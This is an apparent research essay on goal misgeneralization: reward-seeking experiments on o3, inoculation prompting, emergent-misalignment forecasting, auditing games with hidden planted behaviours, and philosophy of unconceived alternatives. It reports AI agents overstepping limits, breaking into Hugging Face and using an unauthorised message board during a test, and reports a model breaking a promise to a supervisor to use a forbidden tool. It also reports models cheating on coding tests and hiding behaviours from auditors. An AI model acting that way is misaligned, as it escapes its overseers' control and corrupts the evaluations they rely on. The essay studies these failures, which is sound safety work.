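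They therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred a style and that, for example, users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy used the style and R₂ is how often the second did, then R₁ − R₂ measures how far the model sided with the grader. Because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move, the researchers usually compared log-odds:

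gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

They first tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it was right for two of the models, but the one trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. The result also means that the method can miss a deliberately trained preference.

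Højmark and colleagues then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' choices increasingly favored the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and European law. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets.

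In a further test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

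This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than an exploit would be, because the task stayed the same and only the beliefs differed. It still doesn't show that the late model valued reward for its own sake. The researchers count a model as reward-seeking whether it treats the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so a schemer could produce the same gap. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes the more sceptical position that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. But the experiment relies only on the narrower claim that a certain change of belief changes behaviour.

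Højmark and colleagues ran the same test on two models that other researchers had trained to exploit their rewards, comparing each with its unmodified counterpart on a choice between two ways of building lists in code. Training on exploits raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

A model could learn a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without learning to care about the grader's preferences. Kimi K2.5 may have learned something closer to such a trick. It may also have learned less from the invented documents, or its concept of its grader may not have matched the one in the documents. Whatever the explanation, knowing that a model exploits its reward is not enough to predict how much it will defer to the grader on unrelated questions of style.

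### The same exploit under different instructions

Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's production training, and that the cheating generalized to wider misalignment, a form of emergent misalignment. The flawed coding rewards explain the cheating, but they don't directly explain the misbehavior in unrelated conversations, which did nothing to help the model pass coding tests. That wider effect depended on what the model had learned from being rewarded for cheating.

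The effect can also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic model that pursued exploits in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. An investigator who tested it only in chat would have reached the wrong conclusion about its motives.

Anthropic's researchers reduced the wider misalignment without removing the exploit. They used inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to permit or request the behaviour that the flawed reward favours. The model still learns to exploit the grader's flaw, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions.

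The wording of the instructions could affect whether training favors a model that follows them. Suppose a program earns one point for each of ten tests it passes, and one of the tests is wrong. If the instructions are to write a correct program, a model that follows them passes nine tests and earns 9 points, while a model that aims to pass every test writes special code for the wrong one and earns 10. Training therefore favors the second model. If the instructions are instead to pass every test by any means, both models write the special code and earn 10, so the reward no longer favors one over the other.

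When a user asks for a correct program after training, the instruction-following model writes one, while the model that aims to pass tests still cheats. The two models behaved identically in training and earned identical rewards, so observers could not have told them apart by the exploit or its score.

Another possible explanation is that the exploit teaches the model something about itself. A model that cheats against instructions is disobeying, and training that rewards this may strengthen a general tendency to disobey or deceive. If the instructions allow the exploit, the model is complying when it writes the same code. The two explanations are compatible, and both attribute the difference to what the model learned, since the exploit is the same.

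In inoculation prompting, the model has permission to cheat during training but not afterwards, and it misbehaves less. The earlier experiment with GPT-4o-mini was nearly the opposite, because the researchers removed the permission before training the model on honest solutions, and it then cheated more. In both cases, a forecast based only on the answers that training rewarded would have been wrong.

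Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. With inoculation prompting, a model might learn to misbehave whenever a prompt resembles the ones that permitted cheating. Such a model would pass ordinary tests, and its developers might wrongly conclude that its motives had improved.

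### Motives in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said early on that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

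Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The strongest evidence about the agents' motive is that they had already found a general way to generate the answers the test asked for, so stealing an answer key would have gained them little. Many had also concluded that their task could not be solved in the permitted way, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. The agents held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by other means. They hoped Hugging Face had information about how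 this check worked.

There was no such check. METR understands that an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it had generated. The break-in was thus unnecessary for a high score, and the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring rule explains it, not the rule OpenAI actually used. Their behaviour followed what they thought the grader would reward, as o3's did in the experiment on promises, but here nobody could compare them with copies that held the opposite belief.

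METR also had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels per agent. Of these, 97 were labeled as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was labeled the primary motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

These numbers are weaker evidence than their precision suggests. METR says the two motives are often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how they were scored. Its staff relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and didn't have time to check the labels carefully. Copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved, and the staff found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The 89 labels also show that OpenAI's first account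 had some basis, even if it named the less important motive.

The agents presumably wanted to understand the scorer for some further purpose, and getting a passing score, the obvious one, doesn't explain everything they did. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, or gave up their chance of passing, to get information for the others. Their written reasoning often mentioned helping peers or the "collective". One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR had not agreed to investigate how the behaviour arose.

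An agent could have joined the attack to raise its own score, to complete its assigned task at any cost, or because it had learned to help other agents. Telling some agents that no one would read their transcripts, or that the test would not be scored, might distinguish these goals. METR has called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. But it could not experiment on the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

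## Whether the recorded learned objectives were foreseen

A learned objective is unforeseen only if nobody had listed it beforehand, so for each demonstration we need to know who, if anyone, had thought of the wrong goal before the experiment. The researchers who recorded the CoinRun agent probably suspected that it had learned a different goal, since they would have had little reason to move the coin otherwise. The video can still look surprising, because the agent runs past the only object that earns it points.

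### Who proposed the demonstrations

Langosco and colleagues took the corner maze from a proposal by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who wanted an example of an agent whose abilities carried over to a new setting but whose goal did not. Hubinger imagined training an agent to reach the end of a maze, always marked by a green arrow, and then testing it in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might fail to do anything sensible, go to the end as intended, or go to the arrow. The later experiment reversed the roles of object and location, because the agent was supposed to find the cheese but went to a location instead. Hubinger had therefore identified both kinds of goal an agent could learn in such a maze, but had not predicted which one it would prefer.

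Hubinger worried that an experiment like this could be trivial, because designers who deliberately make two goals earn identical reward in training shouldn't be very surprised when the agent learns the one they didn't want. Hubinger therefore asked for an environment natural enough to be convincing. The possible proxies also had to be obvious enough to test, because otherwise nobody could tell which one the agent had learned. Given that second requirement, somebody had probably already foreseen the wrong goal that a successful demonstration produces. Hubinger remarked in a footnote that an environment with too many proxies to test is just what people fear with much more advanced systems.

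Matthew Barnett proposed the keys and chests environment in 2019, with chests plentiful in training and keys plentiful in the test. Barnett hoped that the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible, and compared this to the human craving for calories, which were scarce when people evolved. Before reading Barnett's post, a commenter on Hubinger's proposal described the same kind of failure, in which an agent has to do X to do Y, learns to value both, and then does only X once X becomes easy. Barnett identified the right goal but overestimated its effect, predicting that the agent would spend all its time on keys and earn nothing. The trained agent still opened chests along the way.

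In the test with a yellow gem and a red line, the possible objectives were known in advance, since the agent could only go for one or the other. For CoinRun, Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's authors, conceived the demonstration and presumably suspected that the agent might ignore a coin that had moved. But the team did not have to design the training levels to produce this behavior, because the standard game already puts the coin at the far right.

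The team could therefore run the same test on an agent it hadn't trained. Jacob Hilton and colleagues had published a CoinRun agent with a 2020 study of the inner workings of such networks, and their analysis suggested that the network attached value to the coin. In levels with a moved coin, this agent also ran to the end, collecting the coin only by accident. The comparison is slightly imperfect because Hilton's agent had learned on an older version of the game. The network thus had the wrong objective, even though careful inspection of it in ordinary levels had pointed towards the right one. This shows that a wrong goal can go unnoticed when nobody asks about it, but it is only weak evidence that Hilton's team would have failed to list that goal if asked, because they weren't trying to find out what the agent would do if the coin moved.

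Shah and colleagues mostly thought of a wrong goal first and then designed an experiment to produce it. Rohin Shah later recalled, though he warned that some details might be off, that the team knew from the beginning what they wanted the monster gridworld to show. The agent would need shields in short training episodes and would keep collecting them in longer ones, when it should have been collecting apples. The Gopher experiment started from the idea that a system required to gather information for a task might come to value gathering it for its own sake. The team turned this idea into arithmetic problems with unknown variables, and the experiment worked immediately.

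Their paper says that its deliberately designed examples "do not provide much information" on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice. It suggests a more systematic study in which researchers would vary features that had stayed constant during training and count how often a wrong goal appeared in the test. Such a study would also be a fairer test of foresight if the researchers chose the features without a particular proxy in mind.

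Two of the paper's examples, InstructGPT and the agent that followed its misleading partner, came from elsewhere. The agent belonged to another DeepMind project, and Ed Hughes alerted Shah's team to it. Shah said that neither example involved any coaxing, but a failure that nobody set out to produce can still have been foreseen. The agent's training was meant to make it learn from others, so "follow the partner" is an obvious candidate for what it learned. The test used a bot that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, and people are unlikely to build such a bot without wondering whether the agent will follow it. The agent's creators also proposed fixing the problem by training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to copy.

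InstructGPT is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's researchers published its shoplifting answer, and Shah's team later suggested that the model had learned to be informative regardless of harm. Because the team suggested this after seeing the answer, it doesn't tell us whether anyone would have listed that goal beforehand. It is also unclear whether the labellers' feedback favoured the answer. If it did, the model had learned what it was rewarded for.

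### What did surprise the experimenters

The team had to adjust the monster gridworld a good deal before it produced the goal they had in mind. In one early version, the agent learned to run around the grid avoiding the monsters and ignored the shields. This was a sensible way to avoid losing points, so it was an unforeseen strategy for a known reward. The team removed it by making the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, the agent moved almost at random. Shah thought there might have been so many apples and shields that planning a route brought little benefit.

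The tree gridworld began as a version of the same idea for an agent that never stops learning. The team struggled to find a learning algorithm that made the agent competent, and it usually didn't even learn to collect shields. They later noticed that they could show a similar problem without shields, and the agent finally learned when they gave it the simpler task of chopping trees. The team learned mostly about strategies and abilities from the failed attempts in both gridworlds, and they kept changing the environment until an agent learned the goal they were looking for.

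The paper by Shah's team leaves out the summarizer that invented facts. The paper's criteria require an example to have an "attributable goal", meaning a non-trivial task on which the system's behaviour is close to optimal. This reasonably excludes systems that have simply broken, but it also makes it hard to record an objective that nobody can describe. If the summarizer had been competently pursuing something the team had no words for, it might have looked just as odd, and they would have had the same reason to leave it out.

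Langosco and colleagues report being surprised by how long a known proxy lasted in the corner maze after it had become unreliable. Someone can list every goal a system might learn and still misjudge how much contrary experience it takes to dislodge one.

The best evidence of an unlisted goal comes from an agent that spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it already owned. In Barnett's design, a key moved into the agent's inventory when the agent picked it up. The experimenters adapted an existing game that displays the inventory in a corner of the screen, so collected keys stayed visible. A goal of owning keys would have given the agent no reason to pursue them. A goal of reaching anything that looks like a key fits its behaviour better, and Barnett's post did not include that goal.

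It is debatable whether this is a new objective or just a more exact description of the old one. The network might also have been unable to tell a key in the maze from a key in the display, in which case the mistake was one of perception. A reader of the first write-up proposed another description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent opened the remaining chests when it wasn't stuck at the display. It is easier to find a goal that nobody had listed if we divide goals more finely, so a count of unforeseen objectives depends partly on how detailed we expect the list to be.

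### Public forecasts for the maze network

In early 2023, Alex Turner invited the public to predict the results of a project he led on a maze-solving network, which Mini and colleagues later published. The team had also recorded its own predictions, so that its members would not convince themselves afterward that they had known the answers all along. Turner promised to publish the findings whether or not they were impressive.

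Forecasters knew the network's architecture and training method. They also knew that the mouse always started at the bottom left, earned reward for reaching cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region, and had learned to do this reliably. In the questionnaire, they were first asked to describe in their own words how the mouse would behave when the cheese could be anywhere, and then to give probabilities for a long list of statements.

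Four people who posted detailed answers all expected the mouse to show some mixture of heading for the cheese and for the top right. One thought that it would go to the cheese only when it was within about five squares. Another expected it to go straight to the cheese in small mazes, but to visit the top right first in large ones. They were right that both destinations mattered, but this was not a clean test of whether people can think of a goal unaided, because the invitation defined a "decision square" as the place where the mouse must choose between the cheese and the top right. It also linked to the paper by Langosco and colleagues, which had already reported the attraction to the corner. One of the four had talked to the team about its results.

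One forecaster gave probabilities for the features that would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, holding the others fixed. The team then analysed 10,000 mazes that had a decision square, and found four distances that helped to predict the mouse's choice:

| Feature of the maze | Forecaster's probability that it favours the cheese | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square closer to the cheese in a straight line | 70% | Yes |
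| Decision square closer to the cheese along the path | 73% | Yes |
| Cheese closer to the top right in a straight line | 90% | Yes, the strongest effect |
| Decision square closer to the top right region in a straight line | 40% | No, the reverse |

The forecaster gave the correct answer a probability above 50 percent all four times. The team had expected the opposite answer in the last row and couldn't fully explain the result, which also changed sign when they considered that distance by itself. Using the four distances, they correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3 percent of the held-out mazes, compared with 69.1 percent for always guessing that it would.

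The project's most relevant result for listing goals is a mistake by the team. They expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and at first they dismissed mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. In one of these mazes, the mouse settled on the right-hand side, far below the top right region. After seeing several such cases, the team concluded that the mouse's goals were richer than any combination of the two they had listed. Having the list had made it easy to overlook this evidence for some time.

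None of the four forecasters clearly named the missing goal either. One came close by suggesting that the mouse had learned to "go to the right in general". This fits that maze better than the corner does, but in some other mazes the mouse headed for the top centre. Three of them also divided their probability among a single goal, several goals that different situations trigger, and something "weirder than both", which they gave 50, 70 and 99 percent. They were probably right to expect their own descriptions to be incomplete, but a high probability for "something else" would not have helped the team predict where the mouse would go.

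### Predicting emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for an objective that people failed to list. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Someone who was asked beforehand what such a model might learn would naturally have listed "write insecure code" first, and might well have listed nothing else.

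Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, describe misbehaviour of this kind as unexpected, but they wrote more than a year after the discovery, and how surprising a result seems in hindsight is a poor guide to what people would have predicted. Their experiment is more informative because the forecasters had to make predictions without seeing the trained model. These forecasters were AI systems, so the results are only indirect evidence about human foresight.

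The experiment covers 17 language models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, which combine into more than 5,000 questions. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given set of data will make one kind of failure significantly more common, and by more than harmless training would. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. In one, a financial adviser proposes putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and only one of the four replies applauds the plan.

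Some of the data sets contained 1,000 examples of a single narrow flaw, and the researchers wrote these examples so that a safety monitor would not catch them. Others were harmless, or ordinary training data with flawed examples mixed in. A forecaster received a definition of the failure with ten sample questions, 100 training examples, and a description of the model that included how often it already failed. The test used the five most capable models and data sets that were not used to develop the method.

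Leading AI models did poorly when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for the probability that a failure would appear. The researchers measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the 17 models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65. On a set in which half the failures appeared, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8 percent. Models that had to predict the effect of training on themselves scored 0.448.

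A more structured method reached 0.801 and was right 69.7 percent of the time on the balanced set. An AI auditor first searches the data for corrupting patterns and writes a report. A second model uses the report to score how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. The highest score serves as a measure of how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it.

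Nearly all the predictive value gained from reading the data came from the measure of breadth. Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, at 0.785. The models' main difficulty therefore seems to have been working out what to look for in the data. But GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities were still poor, with an average squared error of 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Only about 22 percent of the failures in the test appeared, so always answering "22 percent" would have given an error of about 0.17.

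Every question named a possible failure, so none of these forecasters had to think of one. Someone who is shown data on bad investment advice and asked whether it will make a model deceptive might not have thought of deception on their own. Chen and colleagues leave unknown failures to future work. They suggest withholding some failures while developing a forecaster, then testing whether it can still predict that a data set will cause trouble. Such a forecaster could help a developer decide whether to go ahead with training, but its warning, like the maze forecasters' "something weirder", would not specify what the model was going to do.

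In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on a set of evaluation questions before narrow training, and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards. This method has the same limit, because it depends on someone having already written questions that would reveal the problem.

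### Naming a behaviour that someone has hidden

Auditing games come closer to testing whether people can name a goal that nobody has suggested to them. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams detected the objective. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. The same people also can't play the game again once they know the answer.

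Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could run the game thousands of times. They chose 14 behaviours and trained each into a language model in four different ways, which gave 56 models. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, becoming peppier as a conversation went on, and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They then trained the models not to confess when asked.

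The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not what it was. It questioned the model at length and submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. This tool used a second AI to write many varied openings, which the model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. The continuations often revealed material that the model hid in conversation.

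Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent. Training data will not usually include documents describing a goal that a system picks up by accident, so the high success rates are probably a poor guide to such cases.

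The investigator often had the evidence but didn't think of the right explanation. It could read summaries that directly described the rising enthusiasm of the model that grew peppier, but it mistook this for sycophancy. For a model that cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, an interpretability tool highlighted the format of the problems' inputs and outputs, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that an investigator can easily test an explanation once it has one, and that the hard part is coming up with the right one among so many candidates.

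Suggestions helped the investigator identify some behaviours and hindered it with others. In one version, it could read summaries from Petri, a program that automatically runs models through test conversations, many of which offer a chance to commit serious sabotage. With the summaries, it identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Investigators that had read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas from Petri such as self-preservation, which was not among the 14 behaviours. The summaries drew their attention away from the behaviours the model actually had, much as the two expected goals had done for the maze researchers.

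These success rates are not directly comparable with the forecasting scores. Someone guessing whether a named failure will appear can be right half the time by luck, whereas a random guess about everything a model might have learned is almost never right. Compared with chance, 35.5 percent is impressive, even with ten guesses. But the investigator could question the trained model, while the forecasters had only its training data and some facts about the model. To measure how much harder it is to name a goal than to recognise one, researchers could ask the same people about the same training run twice, first without any options and then with a list of them.

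Even an auditing game may not reward discovering a goal that nobody had thought of. The researchers had to think of each behaviour before planting it, and a guess counts as correct only if it matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove quirks the original model already had. An investigator that accurately described one of these quirks would have scored the same as one that found nothing.

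## Which kind of surprise bears on listing candidate goals

An investigator can misjudge a trained system because its goal is missing from the list of candidates. The investigator can also have the right goal on the list and fail to see what it would lead the system to do. Unforeseen strategies are mostly evidence of trouble with consequences, which suggests the following argument:

1. Listing goal hypotheses means naming objectives that a trained system might pursue.
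2. When a system finds an unforeseen strategy, its designers have already written down the objective on which it scores well. They have missed one of that objective's consequences.
3. When a system acquires an unforeseen learned objective, nobody has listed that objective, and perhaps nobody has thought of it.
4. A record of unforeseen strategies is therefore weak evidence that lists of goals are incomplete. Unforeseen learned objectives would be much stronger evidence.

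An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Surprise at the CoastRunners boat depends on how well people work out consequences, and hardly at all on how many goals they can name, so it is weak evidence about whether they can list the goals that training might produce. Forecasters who could name every such goal but were poor at working out consequences would still be surprised by the boat, because they would have "score points" on their list and expect a race. If they instead worked out consequences perfectly but could name no goal except the reward, they would predict the boat's loop and be surprised when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

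The premise about the reward is weakest where the stated and implemented rewards differ. The designers of the simulated hand knew they were rewarding human approval of a camera image, but they had probably never written down "look as if you are grasping the object". A list with an entry for reward itself, like Kokotajlo's, covers such cases in general terms because that entry includes whatever the training signal turns out to favour, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict the hovering hand.

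### Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives

Philosophers of science have long worried about hypotheses that nobody has thought of. John Stuart Mill observed in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses may both account for the known facts, while "probably a thousand more" are equally possible but beyond what we can conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether light had to be either a swarm of projectiles or a wave, or whether it might be something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this worry to the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who made it into an argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006).

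Stanford questions eliminative inference, in which scientists rule out all but one of several competing theories and conclude that the remaining one is true. This works only if they began with all the plausible candidates. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four of them, the fifth must be guilty. Stanford accepts inferences like that one. But scientists rarely have a complete list of plausible theories about remote subjects, such as the constitution of matter or the Earth's distant past.

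His detailed cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Darwin thought that features of a parent directly cause the matching features of its offspring. Ruhmkorff (2011) recounts in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Darwin did not consider that both might have a common cause, the genetic material. Francis Galton and August Weismann also overlooked other possibilities that biologists later accepted.

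Stanford generalizes from such cases in what he calls the New Induction. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported as well as the ones they accepted. Present scientists are probably in the same position, so they shouldn't believe their best theories insofar as those rest on eliminative inference. Stanford sets aside far-fetched possibilities, such as a demon that fakes all our observations, because they would cast doubt on every belief.

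People who study trained systems often reason by elimination too. They watch an agent, discard the goals that don't fit, and settle on what is left. Langosco and colleagues used a permeable wall to rule out "move to the wall" in favour of "move right". They acknowledged that other objectives might also explain what their agents did, and they only needed to show that some plausible proxy existed.

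### How far the problem carries over to goals

In 1993, before Stanford's argument appeared, Philip Kitcher answered an older worry, that theories may have unknown rivals making exactly the same predictions, with the demand "give us a rival explanation". Many philosophers likewise see no reason to abandon a good theory until someone produces a convincing rival, and Stanford's critics can make the same demand. It is hard to meet in science, where it is often difficult to find even one theory that fits the evidence, but easy to meet for a trained agent. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right would all have earned full reward. The difficulty is knowing which rival goals to take seriously. Kokotajlo remarks that the vast majority of possible goals for a future system fall under "other", but adds that for most of them it is hard to tell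 a plausible story about why training would produce them.

Stanford counts an alternative as serious if some scientific community later accepted it. Magnus objects that seriousness depends on what people know at the time. A physicist in 1785 could reasonably have dismissed the equations of special relativity, because nobody had observed anything moving fast enough for them to matter. A similar doubt applies to the agent that tried to reach the keys in its own inventory display. The test made it obvious that "reach anything that looks like a key" belonged on the list of candidate goals, but a forecaster who had thought of this goal beforehand might sensibly have given it almost no weight. Leaving it out therefore wasn't clearly a failure of imagination.

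Other critics say that Stanford's cases show failures by individual scientists, whereas science is a collective effort. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith point out that the scientific community soon came up with what Darwin and Galton had missed. Ruhmkorff adds that being bad at spotting alternatives doesn't show that many remain, just as people's failure to notice tigers doesn't show that a tiger is usually nearby. If each field has only a few plausible theories, past mistakes have eliminated some of them, making current theories more likely to be right. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) offers a less hopeful view of scientific communities, arguing that a general push for conservatism can discourage scientists from exploring alternatives.

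Past mistakes about AI systems' goals do little to narrow the list of candidates for a new system. Generations of physicists could rule out wrong theories because they were studying the same electrons, but each training run produces a new system whose goals have to be identified separately. Learning that one CoinRun agent doesn't pursue the coin doesn't rule out any candidate goal for a language model.

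Ruhmkorff's complaint about Stanford's sample, on the other hand, applies almost unchanged to published cases of goal misgeneralization. Stanford's examples are successive theories of the same phenomena, so by present standards all but the last must be false. Similarly, an agent is counted as a case of goal misgeneralization only when it turns out not to pursue the intended goal. To estimate how often the true goal is missing from a list of candidates, researchers would also have to count the agents whose goals were on the list.

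Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, works out when a failure to find rivals is good evidence that there are none. Let p be the proportion of theories of some kind that have no equally well-supported rival. Among the theories that do have one, let s be the proportion for which scientists have found it. If they have found no rival to a given theory, the chance that it has none is

1 / (1 + (1 − s)(1/p − 1)).

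If only a fifth of the theories lack a rival, but scientists find existing rivals nine times out of ten, then a theory for which they have found no rival has about a 0.71 chance of lacking one. A good search can therefore make up for a low initial probability.

Dellsén expects s to depend on how easily people can imagine theories in the domain, how open they are to alternatives, how many skilled people are looking, and for how long. Several of these factors are unfavourable for goal hypotheses. Few people study any one system, and they often move on when a newer one appears. A network may also track something with no everyday name, such as brightness in the green channel of an image. One advantage is that researchers can rebuild an agent's surroundings and rerun the agent as often as they like, which Darwin could not do with heredity.

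Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, grants that scientists overlook alternatives but denies that this matters much, because parts of a theory can survive its replacement. For example, the physicists who first studied the electron had very different theories of it, but they all believed in negative charge. They had good reason to, since they could manipulate charged things systematically. Chakravartty calls Stanford's problem a "red herring" because believers in scientific theories already needed its natural answer to respond to older arguments from history. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) report in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* that Juha Saatsi also doubts that Stanford's New Induction is new.

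Partial knowledge of this kind exists for goals as well. Researchers steered a maze-solving mouse by changing one activation, and that finding would stay true however anyone later described the mouse's goal. But people want a goal hypothesis mainly to predict behaviour in new situations, and partial knowledge may not be enough for that. The candidate goals "coin", "wall" and "move right" all predict the same behaviour on ordinary CoinRun levels, but that shared prediction is of no use once the coin moves.

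Stanford traces the failures partly to human cognition. In a passage quoted in *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?*, he writes that our faculties are poorly suited to exhausting such spaces of possibilities. If he is right, the problem would affect goal hypotheses even without a historical record of such failures in AI. It would also affect philosophy, and Mizrahi argues that people who accept the New Induction should stop believing their own conclusion about science for the same reason. Three naturalists are weak evidence for a claim about human faculties. A closer parallel is the AI investigator that had the evidence of a planted behaviour and still failed to think of the right explanation, though it wasn't human.

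Magnus recommends a modest reading of the New Induction, in which it raises doubts case by case, wherever people lack good reason to think their list is complete. This reading applies best to listing an AI system's candidate goals. In the maze with one yellow gem and one red line, the experimenters had limited the possible destinations to those two, but nobody had set such a limit on the goals an agent could learn from CoinRun's walls, enemies, platforms and directions.

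### A list without the right goal

Leaving a goal off the list does more harm than giving it a low probability, because evidence can raise a low probability but cannot raise zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some researchers have never thought of "move right". They give a prior probability of 0.7 to "reach the coin" and 0.3 to "reach the wall", then test the agent with a wall it can pass through. The agent passes through the wall and keeps going right. The researchers judge that an agent pursuing the coin would do this with probability 0.01, and one pursuing the wall with probability 0.02.

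Under Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.007 for the coin and 0.006 for the wall. Dividing each product by their total, 0.013, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.46. These would add up to 1 whatever the agent did, so we can't tell from them that both hypotheses are wrong.

Now suppose the researchers had reserved 5 percent of the prior probability for "something else", shrunk the other priors in proportion, and given "something else" a likelihood of 0.5.

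| Goal | Likelihood | Prior, no reserve | Posterior, no reserve | Prior, with reserve | Posterior, with reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.665 | 0.18 |
| Reach the wall | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.285 | 0.15 |
| Something else | 0.5 | none | none | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The reserve rises from 0.05 to about 0.67. The odds still favor the coin over the wall by seven to six, so the researchers can compare their listed goals as before. They also learn that they should look for a goal they haven't listed.

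The posterior can mislead even more badly when it clearly favors one of the listed hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, imagine a food inspector who orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella. The inspector expects 1 percent of dishes to carry it if the kitchen takes precautions and 20 percent if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a careless one. An inspector who began undecided should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. The inspector then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would explain the results far better than either of the original hypotheses.

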